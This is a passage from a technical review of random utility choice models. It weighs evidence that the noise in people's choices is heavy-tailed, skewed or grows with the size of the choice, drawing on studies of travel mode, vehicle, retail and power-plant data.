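On the test trips, the robit model's log-likelihood was 6.4 points higher than the probit model's. That makes those trips about 600 times as probable under robit, so the result favours heavy tails. But the log-likelihood improved by only 0.7%, compared with 2.4% on the trips used for fitting. Krueger and colleagues call both improvements substantial, which seems generous for the test trips, where just a few trips could account for the gain. With the links scaled as before, a single trip that contradicts a gap of seven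 lowers the log-likelihood by 11.7 points under probit and by 4.0 under robit with two degrees of freedom, a difference larger than the whole gain.

In the generalized model, the estimated degrees of freedom relative to driving were 1.19 for cycling, 4.68 for walking and 18.5 for transit. The noise in the choice between transit and driving was close to normal, with tails lighter than logit's. In the choice between cycling and driving, it was close to Cauchy, with tails so heavy that the variance is infinite. The single estimate of 2.23 is a compromise between these values and describes none of the three comparisons well.

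The size of these estimates may also depend on using driving as the base. Krueger and colleagues warn that the predictions of all three of their models can change depending on which option the analyst picks as the base.

The change barely moved estimates of the value of travel time, which transport planners often want. This value is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost, so odd choices that shrink both weights by the same proportion don't affect it. Predictions of how many people would switch if a fare rose are more sensitive to the change because they depend on how steep the link is at each traveller's utility gap, and the models did disagree on them.

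All of these comparisons are with probit. A standard logit model would have recovered some of the 196 points, because its tails are heavier than the normal distribution's. It would also have lost some because, unlike probit and robit, it doesn't allow the errors of different options to be correlated. The estimate of 2.23 suggests that logit's tails are also too light for these data, but without a direct comparison we can't tell how much of the gain would remain against logit.

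### Rarely chosen options

Dubey and colleagues recommend heavy tails particularly for data in which few people choose some of the options. They illustrate this with commuters who either drive or cycle, where the systematic utilities are

$$V_{\text{car}} = 0.5H - 0.2S, \qquad V_{\text{bicycle}} = -1 - 0.9H + 0.5S$$

and $H$ and $S$ are 1 for people with a high income and for students, and 0 for everyone else. Driving leads by 2.4 for a high-income commuter who is not a student. The chance that this commuter cycles is 0.01 under probit and 0.38 under a robit model with 0.1 degrees of freedom. For a low-income student, driving leads by only 0.3, and the two figures are 0.38 and 0.46.

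They argue that a good model should give cycling a high probability when the commuter does cycle. But the robit model gives the same probability, 0.38, to every high-income commuter who is not a student, including all those who drive. If 1% of these commuters cycle, probit is nearly right and the robit model overstates cycling almost fortyfold. The example shows how heavy tails change a prediction, but not whether the new prediction is better, which depends on how often such commuters cycle.

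Their real data come from a 2018 survey of 1,542 people in Philadelphia. Each respondent faced eight imagined purchases and chose between an electric car, a petrol car and neither. Petrol cars took 64% of the choices, electric cars 32% and neither 4%. The model with $t$-distributed errors had a log-likelihood 200 points higher than the one with normal errors, with 39 parameters instead of 42. When respondents chose neither car, it gave that choice a probability 1.15 times as high, on average, as the normal model did. When they chose either car, the two models' probabilities were almost the same.

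The gain of 200 points is weaker evidence of heavy tails in choices than it seems, because the model also explains how many miles each household drives in a year and applies the same degrees of freedom to the errors in mileage and choice. Dubey and colleagues write that heavy tails are more common in continuous quantities such as mileage. A few households with very high mileage could account for much of the improvement even if the noise in their choices were normal.

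The $t$ model's advantage disappeared out of sample. The researchers fitted both models to 70% of the sample and predicted the other 30%, repeating this five times. The normal model predicted petrol cars and the choice of neither slightly better, but the differences were well within chance. It also gave the rare option a higher probability than the $t$ model did among some groups of respondents. Dubey and colleagues suspect that this is because every part of the $t$ model had to share one value of $\nu$.

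Unlike in London, the choice of error distribution changed the money values. For a car with a range of 150 miles, the estimated willingness to pay for one more mile was \$212 with $t$-distributed errors and \$153 with normal ones. For an hour less of charging time, it was \$96 and \$60, respectively. The normal model also predicted responses about 1.5 times as large to a 25% cut in the price of parking an electric car. Neither model clearly predicted better, so the survey doesn't settle which figures a city should use.

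Dubey and colleagues let $\nu$ vary with respondents' characteristics and interpret it as a measure of uncertainty. They consider a person with a low $\nu$ more certain, since changes in utility affect that person's choices less. This seems doubtful. A link with very few degrees of freedom rises steeply near zero and is then almost flat, so a person with such a link chooses clearly worse options quite often. Someone with firm views that the analyst failed to observe would choose this way, but so would someone who answered half the questions without reading them.

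### Heavy tails in artificial data

Peyhardi's evidence is a warning about how to read a very low $\nu$. He used a well-known data set of 210 choices among air, bus, car and train for journeys between Sydney and Melbourne, which textbooks have long used to compare choice models. His model differs from the usual robit model. It applies the link to each option's share against a single reference option,

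$$\frac{P_j}{P_j + P_{\text{ref}}} = F_\nu(d_j),$$

where $d_j$ is the systematic advantage of option $j$ over the reference. With a logistic link this is ordinary logit, and the choice of reference makes no difference. With a $t$ link it does.

The logit model had a log-likelihood of −185.9. With air, bus or train as the reference, the best $t$ link improved on this by at most 2.4 points. With the car as the reference, the best $t$ link had 0.2 degrees of freedom and raised the log-likelihood to −142.0. Peyhardi preferred a $t$ link with 0.45 degrees of freedom because its estimates were more stable. Under this link, the weight on waiting time at the terminal was 146 times the weight on cost, compared with 4 times under logit. Cost, household income and the number of people travelling no longer had a significant effect.

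Peyhardi then looked at the raw data and found that waiting times determined every choice. All 22 travellers with waiting times of 69 minutes for the plane, 35 for the bus and 34 for the train had driven. When only the plane's time differed from these values, everybody had flown, even if the wait was longer than 69 minutes. The same held for the bus and the train. He concluded that these could not be real observations. One simple explanation is that whoever compiled the file entered a standard waiting time for every mode that a traveller had not used.

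The gain of 44 points is therefore not evidence about the noise in travellers' choices. A $t$ link with very low $\nu$ is nearly a step function, so it fits data in which a difference of a few minutes in one column reveals the choice. Peyhardi presents the episode as a success for robust models, and in one sense it was, because the strange estimates led him to the problem. But an analyst who reported only the log-likelihood and the degrees of freedom would have seemed to have the strongest evidence anywhere for heavy tails.

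An earlier heavy-tailed model, from Benoit and colleagues (2016), gives the utility differences a Laplace distribution instead of a $t$-distribution. The Laplace has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. According to Krueger and colleagues, tests on simulated and real data showed the model to be less sensitive to odd choices than probit. The logistic distribution's tails also shrink exponentially, so the loss for an odd choice grows in proportion to the utility gap under both the Laplace model and logit. This result is therefore a reason to prefer logit to probit, but it isn't evidence that tails are heavier than logit's.

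### Missing bicycles and misreported choices

The very heavy tails for cycling in London have a plain possible cause, which is that many people don't own a bicycle. Suppose that 60% of travellers could cycle and that a logit model describes their choices between cycling and driving perfectly. The other 40% drive however attractive cycling would be. The share who cycle is then

$$P(\text{cycle}) = 0.6 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

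and it never exceeds 60%, even for a short trip on a sunny day when the car would sit in traffic. An analyst who doesn't know who owns a bicycle sees a large group of people turn down an option that looks clearly better. A robit model cannot put a ceiling on the curve, so it comes as close as it can with a curve that climbs very slowly, and that means a low $\nu$.

The estimates for the other modes fit this account. Most Londoners can take a bus or a train, and the tails for transit were almost normal. Nearly everyone can walk, but some people cannot manage a long walk, and the estimate for walking fell in between. This is only a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by adding bicycle ownership to the model, or by removing cycling from the options of people without a bicycle, and checking whether $\nu$ rises.

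Errors in the record can have a similar effect. A respondent may tick the wrong box, or a clerk may enter the wrong code. Jerry Hausman and colleagues (1998) handled such cases by adding two error rates to the choice model:

$$P(\text{record shows } 1) = \alpha_0 + (1 - \alpha_0 - \alpha_1)\,F(d)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the chance that the record shows option 1 when the person chose option 2, and $\alpha_1$ is the chance of the reverse. Lapses lead to the same formula. If a person answers at random in a share $\lambda$ of choices, both error rates equal $\lambda/2$, so we cannot tell from choice data alone whether the traveller answered at random or the clerk recorded the wrong choice. The missing-bicycles example also fits the formula, with $\alpha_0 = 0$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.4$.

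At moderate utility gaps, a misreporting model and a robit model can look almost the same. They differ at large gaps, because the misreporting curve levels off at the error rate while the $t$ curve keeps falling towards zero. The next table compares a $t$ link (two degrees of freedom, scaled as before) with a logistic link in which people answer 4% of the questions at random.

| Utility gap | Share choosing the worse option, $t$ link | Share choosing the worse option, logistic link with lapses |
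|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The two curves cross at a gap of a little over six. At a gap of ten, an analyst would need about 1,000 choices to have the usual 80% chance of telling them apart, even if the gap were known exactly. Travel surveys seldom contain that many choices at so large a gap, but laboratory experiments can be designed to collect them.

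The two models also differ in how much a contrary choice affects the fit. In the misreporting model with a floor of 2%, no single choice can lower the log-likelihood by more than 3.9 points, and the influence of a contrary choice shrinks toward zero as the gap grows, so the choice is in effect treated as a mistake. Under a $t$-distribution, the influence settles at a constant level, so the choice always affects the fit.

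Krueger and colleagues' reasons for using a robit model include misreporting and behaviour that doesn't maximize utility. They use heavy tails partly to protect against bad data, which can work even if the noise in people's preferences isn't heavy-tailed. Better predictions from a robit model than from probit therefore show that heavy tails are useful, but not that the noise in people's preferences has them.

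Protection of this kind doesn't require a new noise distribution either. *Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties* (2024) keeps the logistic link and guards against errors in the recorded features by penalizing large differences between the weights of different options. In a case study with several options, averaged over 30 runs, a moderate penalty lowered the log-likelihood on the data used for fitting from −871.5 to −923.7. On the test data, it raised the log-likelihood from −988.5 to −942.0 and the share of correct predictions from 54.0% to 56.5%. Smaller weights can thus improve predictions without a change in the assumed shape of the noise. If a robit model beats an unpenalized probit model on new data, that therefore doesn't show that heavier tails are needed, and a comparison with penalized logit would be a harder test.

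## Is the noise skewed?

Heavy tails make large surprises more common in both directions, while skew makes them mostly good or mostly bad. A shopper and an analyst both know the brand and price of a pair of running shoes, but only the shopper tries them on, so fit is noise to the analyst. If most pairs fit tolerably and a few fit very well, the noise has a long right tail, as the Gumbel errors of a logit model do. If most fit well and a few pinch badly, it has a long left tail.

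*Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (Carson, Sun and Sun, 2024) describes the direction of skew as whether the chooser's private information is more likely to raise an option's utility or to lower it. That depends on the point of comparison, since a Gumbel error is above the peak of its distribution 63% of the time but above its average only 43% of the time. Adding the same constant to every option's error changes no choices, so neither percentage matters in itself. The important property is that the largest Gumbel errors raise an option's utility.

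Skew also depends on which features the analyst records. Buses usually run close to schedule but are occasionally very late, so if a survey omits punctuality, the error for the bus has a long left tail. Adding punctuality to the model might remove the skew.

The simplest left-skewed alternative to the Gumbel distribution is its mirror image, with the cumulative function $1 - \exp(-e^{x})$. Carson and colleagues came to it by accident, when a slip of sign in a simulation reversed their Gumbel errors and the estimates came out wrong. A more extreme alternative is the exponomial model, in which

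$$U_i = V_i - \varepsilon_i$$

and $\varepsilon_i$ has an exponential distribution, which is never negative. Here $V_i$ is a ceiling, the utility of the option when nothing is wrong with it, and the noise can only subtract from it.

### Five pairs of shoes

Carson and colleagues imagine a shop with five pairs of running shoes. Each pair has the same systematic utility for every customer. The next table shows the share of customers who buy each pair under Gumbel errors and under their mirror image. The last column adds the exponomial model, with errors of the same standard deviation.

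| Systematic utility | Gumbel errors | Mirror-image errors | Exponomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.6% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 9.7% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| 1.50 | 26.5% | 29.4% | 29.1% |
| 2.00 | 43.7% | 52.7% | 61.4% |

The weakest pair sells more than twice as well under Gumbel errors as under mirror-image ones, though the utilities and the amount of noise are identical. Gumbel errors have a long right tail, so a customer may find that the weakest pair fits wonderfully and buy it for that reason alone. With the mirror-image errors, which have a long left tail, this hardly ever happens, and customers buy the weakest pair mainly when all four better pairs disappoint them. Normal errors, which have no skew, give the weakest pair about 6% of sales and the strongest about 45%.

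The exponomial model makes this reasoning exact. Let $s$ be the average size of the errors. The weakest pair can win only if every better pair $j$ falls short of its ceiling by more than $V_j - V_1$, which has probability $e^{-(V_j - V_1)/s}$. Once they have all fallen that far, the exponential distribution puts all $n$ options on an equal footing, so the weakest wins with probability

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{n}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{s}\sum_{j}(V_j - V_1)\Big).$$

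For the shoes, the gaps add up to 3.75 and $s$ is 1.28, which gives 1.1%.

Carson and colleagues conjecture that left-skewed noise might be one reason new products often sell worse than market researchers predict. An analyst who knew the utilities but assumed Gumbel errors would forecast a 7.6% share for the weakest pair when the true share was 3.2%. In practice, analysts estimate the utilities from choices, and those estimates partly offset the mistaken assumption about the noise.

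In simulations with 500 choices and errors that mirrored the Gumbel distribution a logit model assumes, the model overstated the weights on the options' features by about 37% with five options, 51% with eight and 60% with eleven. The ratios between weights stayed close to the truth, so an estimate such as the dollar value of a minute would still be roughly right. But larger weights imply less noise in a logit model, so an analyst using one would conclude that people choose more consistently when they have more options, even if their noise had not changed.

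### Why pairs hide the direction of skew

With only two options, the direction of skew makes no difference. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be independent Gumbel errors, and let $d = V_1 - V_2$. Under Gumbel errors, option 1 wins when $V_1 + g_1 > V_2 + g_2$, or

$$g_2 - g_1 < d.$$

Under mirror-image errors, option 1 wins when $V_1 - g_1 > V_2 - g_2$, or

$$g_1 - g_2 < d.$$

Because $g_1$ and $g_2$ are independent and have the same distribution, we can swap them without changing the probability. Both events therefore have probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, the logistic curve. The swap doesn't depend on the Gumbel formula, so any noise distribution gives the same choice probabilities as its mirror image. In the exponomial model, for instance, the error difference follows the symmetric Laplace distribution. Labels on pairs of language model responses can't show which way such errors are skewed, however many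 labels we collect.

A link $F$ that applies to every pair in either order must be symmetric, but the noise for a particular pair can still be skewed. Suppose a shopper knows exactly what a familiar coffee is worth, while the utility of a new one falls below a fixed maximum by an exponentially distributed amount. If the two have the same average utility, the new coffee is better 63% of the time, but when it is worse, it is worse by a larger margin on average.

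With three options, the two directions give different choice probabilities. Option 1 loses if option 2 beats it or option 3 beats it. Adding the probabilities of these two events counts the cases where both beat it twice, so we have to correct for the overlap:

$$P(1) = 1 - P(2 \text{ beats } 1) - P(3 \text{ beats } 1) + P(\text{both beat } 1).$$

The first two probabilities on the right are logistic. The last is the probability that option 1 comes last. Under mirror-image errors, reversing every sign turns the worst option into the best one under Gumbel errors, so the logit formula applies with its signs reversed:

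$$P(1) = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{V_1-V_2}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{V_1-V_3}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{V_1-V_2}+e^{V_1-V_3}}.$$

If the noise follows a reversed Gumbel distribution, options with utilities 0, 1 and 2 get shares of 5.3%, 24.5% and 70.2%, while the logit formula gives 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%. The number of terms in the reversed Gumbel formula doubles with each added option and reaches 16,384 with fifteen options.

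Rankings show the direction of skew more clearly. If the three options are A, B and C, from highest to lowest utility, Gumbel errors lead 21.6% of people to swap the top two (B, A, C) and 17.9% to swap the bottom two (A, C, B). With mirror-image errors, the two percentages are swapped. In both cases, A ranks above B 73% of the time, B above C 73% and A above C 88%, so the paired comparisons within the rankings are identical. An analyst who knew that the utility gap between A and B equalled the gap between B and C would need about 570 rankings for the usual 80% chance of telling the two kinds of error apart. The same reasoning would apply to annotators who rank three or more responses at once.

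A shop could also test for skew by changing what it offers. If it sold only the weakest and the strongest of the five pairs of shoes, 85% of customers would buy the strongest under either kind of error. With all five on offer, the strongest pair's share of the sales that go to these two would still be 85% under Gumbel errors, but 94% under mirror-image errors. About 220 customers in each condition would be enough to see the difference.

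Such a shift can also happen when some of the shoes resemble each other or when customers differ in taste. Carson and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone had the same tastes but most people had mirror-image errors. When at least three quarters of people had these errors and there were seven or more options, a standard test wrongly found that tastes differed.

### Fishing trips, vehicles, crackers and power plants

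Carson and colleagues compared the two directions on six sets of choices. Anglers chose between the beach, a pier, a private boat and a charter boat. Survey respondents chose among six imaginary vehicles that ran on petrol, electricity, methanol or natural gas. A panel of 136 households bought saltine crackers. In the other three sets, managers of coal-fired power plants, grouped by how the state regulated them, chose how to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions.

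The table gives the log-likelihoods. All three models have the same number of parameters and the same noise variance.

| Data | Choices | Most options | Logit formula | Mirror-image formula | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 1,182 | 4 | −1,215.1 | −1,213.2 | −1,218.9 |
| Vehicles | 4,654 | 6 | −7,394.6 | −7,388.8 | −7,389.5 |
| Crackers | 3,289 | 4 | −3,347.6 | −3,347.1 | −3,344.5 |
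| Deregulated plants | 227 | 15 | −339.1 | −345.4 | −343.2 |
| Public plants | 113 | 15 | −78.5 | −86.3 | −82.4 |
| Regulated plants | 292 | 15 | −359.7 | −365.0 | −366.0 |

Carson and colleagues report that left-skewed errors fit better than right-skewed ones in all six cases, by 0.5 to 7.8 points, but the direction of the skew depends on what the errors measure. In the power plant model, managers want a low cost, so the errors are errors in cost. A long left tail in cost means that a technology is sometimes much cheaper than the engineering data suggest, which is a long right tail in its appeal. The better-fitting formula for the power plants is therefore ordinary logit, as Carson and colleagues point out. When errors are measured by how much the chooser likes an option, left-skewed errors fit better in three data sets and right-skewed errors fit better in the other three.

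The evidence for left skew among the consumers is weak. The vehicle choices are about 350 times as probable under the mirror-image formula as under logit, a gap of 5.9 points. But normal errors, which have no skew, improve on logit by 5.1 points. The vehicle data are therefore evidence against a long right tail, but they barely distinguish a long left tail from no skew. For crackers, the mirror-image formula and logit differ by only half a point, and normal errors fit better than either. For fishing, the two formulas differ by 1.9 points, and their predicted probabilities have a correlation of 0.998.

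The power plant data give stronger evidence of skew than the vehicle data, and the skew is in the direction that logit already assumes. For both deregulated and public plants, the fit with normal errors falls between the fits of logit and its mirror image, as we would expect if skew were responsible for the gaps. For the public plants, the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gives to the chosen technology is 49.9% under logit and 46.6% under the mirror image. For vehicles, it is 20.42% and 20.44%. Skew can make more difference with the plants' fifteen options than with the vehicles' six. But there are only 113 public plants, and some managers chose for several plants, so the choices are not fully independent.

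Such rankings were usually correct in the simulations. With 500 choices among five options, the model that had generated the data had the higher log-likelihood in 93% of runs when the errors were mirror-image and in 88% when they were Gumbel. In a formal test, the right model was significantly better in only 47% and 31% of runs, respectively. Both results assume that one of the two models is exactly right, which is unlikely for real anglers and car buyers.

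Models that fit almost equally well can still produce different estimates. In the vehicle data, the confidence intervals from logit and the mirror-image model overlapped barely or not at all for 6 of the 21 weights. Driving range mattered less in the mirror-image model, and cost per mile mattered more. In the power plant data, the main conclusion held under both directions of skew. Managers of deregulated plants gave weight to capital costs, and there was no clear sign that the other managers did.

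An earlier comparison, Hu's *Logit models* (2005), gave a similarly weak result. It applied both kinds of extreme value error to choices among three types of bread. According to Carson and colleagues, the mirror-image model fitted slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the variation from changing a technical setting in the estimation.

### Skew in particular brands

All of these comparisons give every option the same skew. *A Multinomial Probit Model for Asymmetric Choice Responses* (Looi, Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering, 2026) lets the skew differ between options. It replaces the normal distribution in probit with a skew-normal one, which has an extra parameter for each option that describes the skew of its utility relative to a base option. When these parameters are zero, the distribution is normal.

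They fitted the model to 2,657 purchases of six laundry detergent brands and 4,956 purchases of four ketchup brands. Among the detergents, EraPlus had a clear long right tail relative to the base brand, Wisk. A small brand called All probably had one too, and the other three showed no clear skew. Among the ketchups, only Del Monte showed clear skew, also with a long right tail relative to the base brand, Heinz. Skew from a base brand should have appeared in every comparison with that brand, so the skew probably comes from EraPlus and Del Monte themselves.

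Loyal customers could produce this pattern. If a minority of households strongly prefer EraPlus and the rest are indifferent to it, the brand's errors will have a long right tail, even if no household's own choices are noisy. Looi and colleagues list brand loyalty, loss aversion and the cost of switching as possible causes, but say that their model cannot identify which is responsible.

The gains in prediction were small. On purchases held out from the fitting, the average log-likelihood per purchase rose from −1.3231 to −1.3202 for detergent and from −0.9832 to −0.9826 for ketchup. The detergent gain adds up to 1.5 points of log-likelihood over a test set of about 530 purchases. Looi and colleagues found the gains statistically significant over 300 random splits of the data, but the splits reuse the same purchases, so the test probably overstates the evidence.

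But a small gain does not prove that the skew is small. When Looi and colleagues simulated choices with strong skew, the correct model beat probit by only 0.0024 per choice on new data, slightly less than the gain for detergent. For most choices, the skewed and symmetric models make nearly the same predictions. They differ more in their predictions about price changes. At the average price of EraPlus, the skewed model predicted that a price rise would drive away more of the brand's customers, and send more of them to its rival Solo, than probit did.

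### Asymmetric choice curves

Data in which one option is rare have led transport researchers to a related question. Far more Americans drive to work than cycle, for example. In a logit model, if a commuter has a 50% chance of cycling, improving the cycle route raises that chance by exactly as much as an equal deterioration lowers it. Brathwaite and Walker (2016), in *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice*, developed four models without this symmetry.

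One of the oldest asymmetric curves for two outcomes is the complementary log-log curve, $P = 1 - \exp(-e^{V})$. Starting from 50%, one more unit of utility raises the probability to 85%, and one unit less lowers it to 23%. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of the mirror-image Gumbel distribution, so it describes a choice in which the difference between the two options' errors has that skewed distribution. Brathwaite and Walker extended curves of this kind to any number of options. They keep essentially the logit formula, but first transform each utility using a curve whose shape they estimate from the data.

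On travel data, most of the asymmetric models had much higher log-likelihoods than logit, both on the choices used for fitting and on new ones. They also gave different answers from logit in two policy applications. This is stronger support for asymmetry than the small gaps in the shoppers' and anglers' data, but it is not direct evidence of skewed noise. The models pass utility through a curve before it enters the logit formula, which is the same as keeping Gumbel errors and making systematic utility a curved function of the features. The better fit could therefore come from curved utility rather than skewed noise, for example if ten extra minutes matter more on a short ride than on a long one.

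Brathwaite and Walker also note that an option's rarity does not by itself show that the choice curve is asymmetric. Few people may cycle simply because cycling has a low utility for most commuters, and a symmetric model can easily account for that.

### Utility with a ceiling

Paleti justifies the skew in the exponomial model by arguing that buyers who know the market well know what a product should cost, and its appeal falls quickly once the price passes that level. The amount people are willing to pay then has a long left tail. A ceiling on appeal also makes sense for routes, since the best possible journey would take no time and cost no money, and related models of route choice set the ceiling at zero.

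*The Exponomial Choice Model* (Alptekinoğlu and Semple, 2013) revived the model from Carlos Daganzo's 1979 work and used it to study which products a shop should stock and at what prices. Unlike probit, the model has exact formulas for the choice probabilities with any number of options.

The evidence from retail is mixed. *The exponomial choice model for assortment optimization* (Aouad, Feldman and Segev, 2023) studies how a shop should pick its range of products when customers follow this model. The abstract in London Business School's repository describes two case studies, one of travel choices in a transit app and one of retail purchases, in which the exponomial model predicted about as well as logit. The abstract in *Management Science* reports higher accuracy than logit on several real data sets. The advantage depended on how large the choice probabilities were and how evenly they were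 spread over the options.

They also estimated how much the choice of model affects a shop's earnings. Using data in which people had ranked all the products, they simulated sales from the product range that each fitted model recommended. The exponomial model's range earned 3% to 4% more on average. The customers were partly simulated and no shop has yet reported such a gain, so the figure is an estimate of what a shop might earn.

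Unequal noise can also look like skew in the exponomial model. The basic model gives every product the same noise scale. *Heteroscedastic Exponomial Choice* (Alptekinoğlu and Semple, 2021) extends it to let each product have its own scale, and keeps exact formulas for the choice probabilities. A fair test of the ceiling would compare this extended model with a logit model that also lets the noise scale vary between products.

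## Does the noise grow with the size and difficulty of the choice?

Noise can differ between choices as well as between options. Someone may misjudge the travel time of each route by a couple of minutes when comparing two routes across town, and by half an hour when comparing two routes across the country. A logit model with one noise scale applies the same amount of noise to every comparison, regardless of its size, its difficulty, or whether it comes first or sixteenth in a survey.

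### Ten minutes on a short trip and on a long one

Suppose one route takes 10 minutes, another takes 20, and nothing else matters. If a minute is worth 0.1 units of utility, logit gives the faster route a 73% share. It gives the same share when the routes take 190 and 200 minutes, because only the difference enters the formula.

Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2007), in *Circumventing the problem of the scale*, multiply systematic utility by the error instead of adding the two:

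$$U_i = V_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad V_i < 0, \quad \varepsilon_i > 0$$

$V_i$ is negative because it stands for a cost, such as a weighted sum of travel time and fare. If we write $C_i = -V_i$ for that cost, option 1 wins when $C_1\varepsilon_1 < C_2\varepsilon_2$. Taking logarithms preserves the order and turns the products into sums:

$$-\ln C_1 - \ln \varepsilon_1 \;>\; -\ln C_2 - \ln \varepsilon_2$$

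This is an ordinary random utility model in which systematic utility is minus the logarithm of cost. If each $-\ln \varepsilon_i$ is a Gumbel error divided by a constant $\lambda$, the logit formula gives

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \ln (C_2/C_1)}} = \frac{C_1^{-\lambda}}{C_1^{-\lambda} + C_2^{-\lambda}}$$

Only the ratio of the costs matters now. Fosgerau and Bierlaire estimated $\lambda$ at 5.37 for Danish train passengers. At that value, if time is the only cost, 98% of travellers would choose a 10-minute route over a 20-minute one, but only 57% would choose a 190-minute route over a 200-minute one.

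When the error multiplies travel time, the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to that time. At $\lambda = 5.37$ it is about a fifth of the travel time, or 2 minutes on a 10-minute trip and nearly 40 minutes on a 190-minute one.

The model requires costs that are always positive and have a meaningful zero. Adding half an hour to both routes changes the ratio of their costs and therefore the prediction, but it makes no difference in ordinary logit. The model can't handle an option that some people would pay for and others would pay to avoid.

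Fosgerau and Bierlaire present the model as a way to avoid estimating how the noise scale varies between people, because any factor that multiplies all of one person's utilities cancels out. But $\lambda$ is the same for everyone, so the model can't represent careless travellers as noisier than careful ones, although it does allow more noise for long trips than for short ones.

### Danish and Swiss travellers

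Fosgerau and Bierlaire tested the model on stated choice surveys, in which people choose between imagined trips. The Danish respondents chose between two routes that differed in cost, travel time, waiting time and similar features. The table gives the log-likelihoods of three models: a simple one with added errors, a simple one with multiplied errors, and a richer one with added errors in which tastes also vary between people, partly with income.

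| Danish survey | Choices | Added errors | Added errors, varying tastes | Multiplied errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 3,455 | −1,970.9 | −1,914.1 | −1,799.1 |
| Bus | 7,751 | −4,255.6 | −4,124.2 | −3,958.4 |
| Car | 8,589 | −5,070.4 | −4,620.6 | −4,304.0 |

Switching from added to multiplied errors gained 172 points for train, 297 for bus and 766 for car. Letting tastes vary while keeping added errors gained only 57, 131 and 450 points. The simple models with added and multiplied errors have the same number of parameters, so the gain from switching doesn't come from extra flexibility, though Fosgerau and Bierlaire did not test any of the models on new choices. For car drivers, the switch raised the typical (geometric average) probability that the simple model gave to the chosen route from 55% to 61%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

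Switching from added to multiplied errors also changed the estimates of travellers' preferences. The estimated value of avoiding one change of train fell from 23 minutes on board to 7, and the money value of a minute on board fell by half. In the London data, by contrast, switching to heavy-tailed errors barely changed the value of time.

The Swiss results are weaker. On 3,501 choices by rail passengers, the simple model with multiplied errors fitted 8 points worse than the one with added errors. When both models allowed tastes to vary, the one with multiplied errors fitted 26 points better.

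A third survey asked Swiss travellers to choose between the car, the regular train and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed train. Fosgerau and Bierlaire fitted 16 variants of each model by switching four refinements on and off, and the model with multiplied errors fitted better in 10 of them. It fitted 200 points better with none of the refinements, but 31 points worse with all four. Its worst result, 297 points behind, is probably due to a computing failure, because the model fitted worse than a simpler version of itself.

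One of the refinements lets the weights on travel time and train frequency vary randomly between people. Without it, multiplied errors fit better in six of the eight variants, by up to 252 points. With it, they fit better in only four, by at most 27 points. So some of the noise that seemed to grow with the size of the trip was probably variation in taste. The Danish train data don't match this explanation, since the advantage of multiplied errors there rose from 172 points to 239 when both models allowed for differences in taste and income.

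These figures come from the 2007 report, whose abstract says the multiplicative model mostly outperformed the additive one. The abstract of the journal version, *Discrete choice models with multiplicative error terms* (2009), is a little more cautious, reporting large improvements "in several cases". Both abstracts say the gain was sometimes larger than the gain from letting tastes vary.

If noise grows with trip length, that could also explain some of the heavy tails that researchers find in travel data. A $t$-distributed error is a normal error whose scale varies from choice to choice, so a model with the same noise scale for short and long trips may produce a low estimate of the degrees of freedom. We could check this by fitting a robit model to the logarithm of cost.

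### Between sums and products

The noise may grow with cost, but less than proportionally. Paleti describes a model by Chikaraishi and Nakayama that covers the range between the two forms. It combines the cost $C$ of an option and its error $\varepsilon$ by an operation called the $q$-product:

$$C \otimes_q \varepsilon = \left[C^{1-q} + \varepsilon^{1-q} - 1\right]^{1/(1-q)}$$

At $q = 0$ this is the sum $C + \varepsilon - 1$, and the model is logit. As $q$ approaches 1 it becomes the product $C\varepsilon$. In between, people in effect compare options by $C^{1-q}$. With $q = 0.5$, for example, they compare the square roots of the costs, so saving 10 minutes on a 20-minute trip counts 3.7 times as much as saving 10 minutes on a 200-minute one. Under logit the two savings count equally, and with multiplied errors the first counts 13.5 times as much.

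Paleti reports that the $q$-product model fitted better than logit for choices of both route and travel mode. Fosgerau and Bierlaire propose a similar model, with a parameter that equals 1 when errors are added and approaches 0 when they are multiplied, but they did not estimate the parameter.

Transport researchers also call the model with multiplied errors "weibit", because $\varepsilon$ has a Weibull distribution. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Alternate closed-form weibit-based model for assessing travel choice with an oddball alternative*, extend it to choices in which one option has features that the others lack, such as a self-driving car among ordinary ones. The cost of the unusual option is the product of two costs, one for its shared features and one for its unique ones, and each has its own error. An earlier logit model for such choices gave the unusual option exactly twice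 the variance of the others, however long or short the trip. In the weibit version, the ratio depends on the costs. (Gu and colleagues write that an option's variance is proportional to its average cost. Under their formula it is the standard deviation that is proportional, so doubling the cost quadruples the variance.)

A related idea in consumer research is that people value each option relative to the whole set. *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* reports two experiments in which people's choices were closest to a model that divides each option's value by a quantity that depends on the other options available. Economists who study lotteries use a similar model, called contextual utility, in which the range of prizes on offer sets the noise scale.

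### Putting difficulty into the noise scale

A large choice need not be a hard one. To study difficulty, researchers keep the logit formula with added errors and let the scale parameter depend on the task:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\mu_n V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_n V_j}}$$

$\mu_n$ is the scale parameter for choice $n$, and a higher value means less noise. The analyst writes $\mu_n$ as a function of measurable features of the task, such as the number of options, and estimates that function together with the utility weights.

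Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, summarize difficulty in one number, the entropy of the choice:

$$H_n = -\sum_j Q_j \ln Q_j, \qquad \mu_n = \exp(\theta_1 H_n + \theta_2 H_n^2)$$

$Q_j$ is the probability that a plain logit model with $\mu_n = 1$ would give option $j$. Entropy is near zero when one option is much more attractive than the rest and highest when all are equally attractive. For two options, it is 0.69 if the probabilities are equal and 0.33 if they are 90% and 10%. It also rises with the number of options, to 1.10 for three equally attractive ones.

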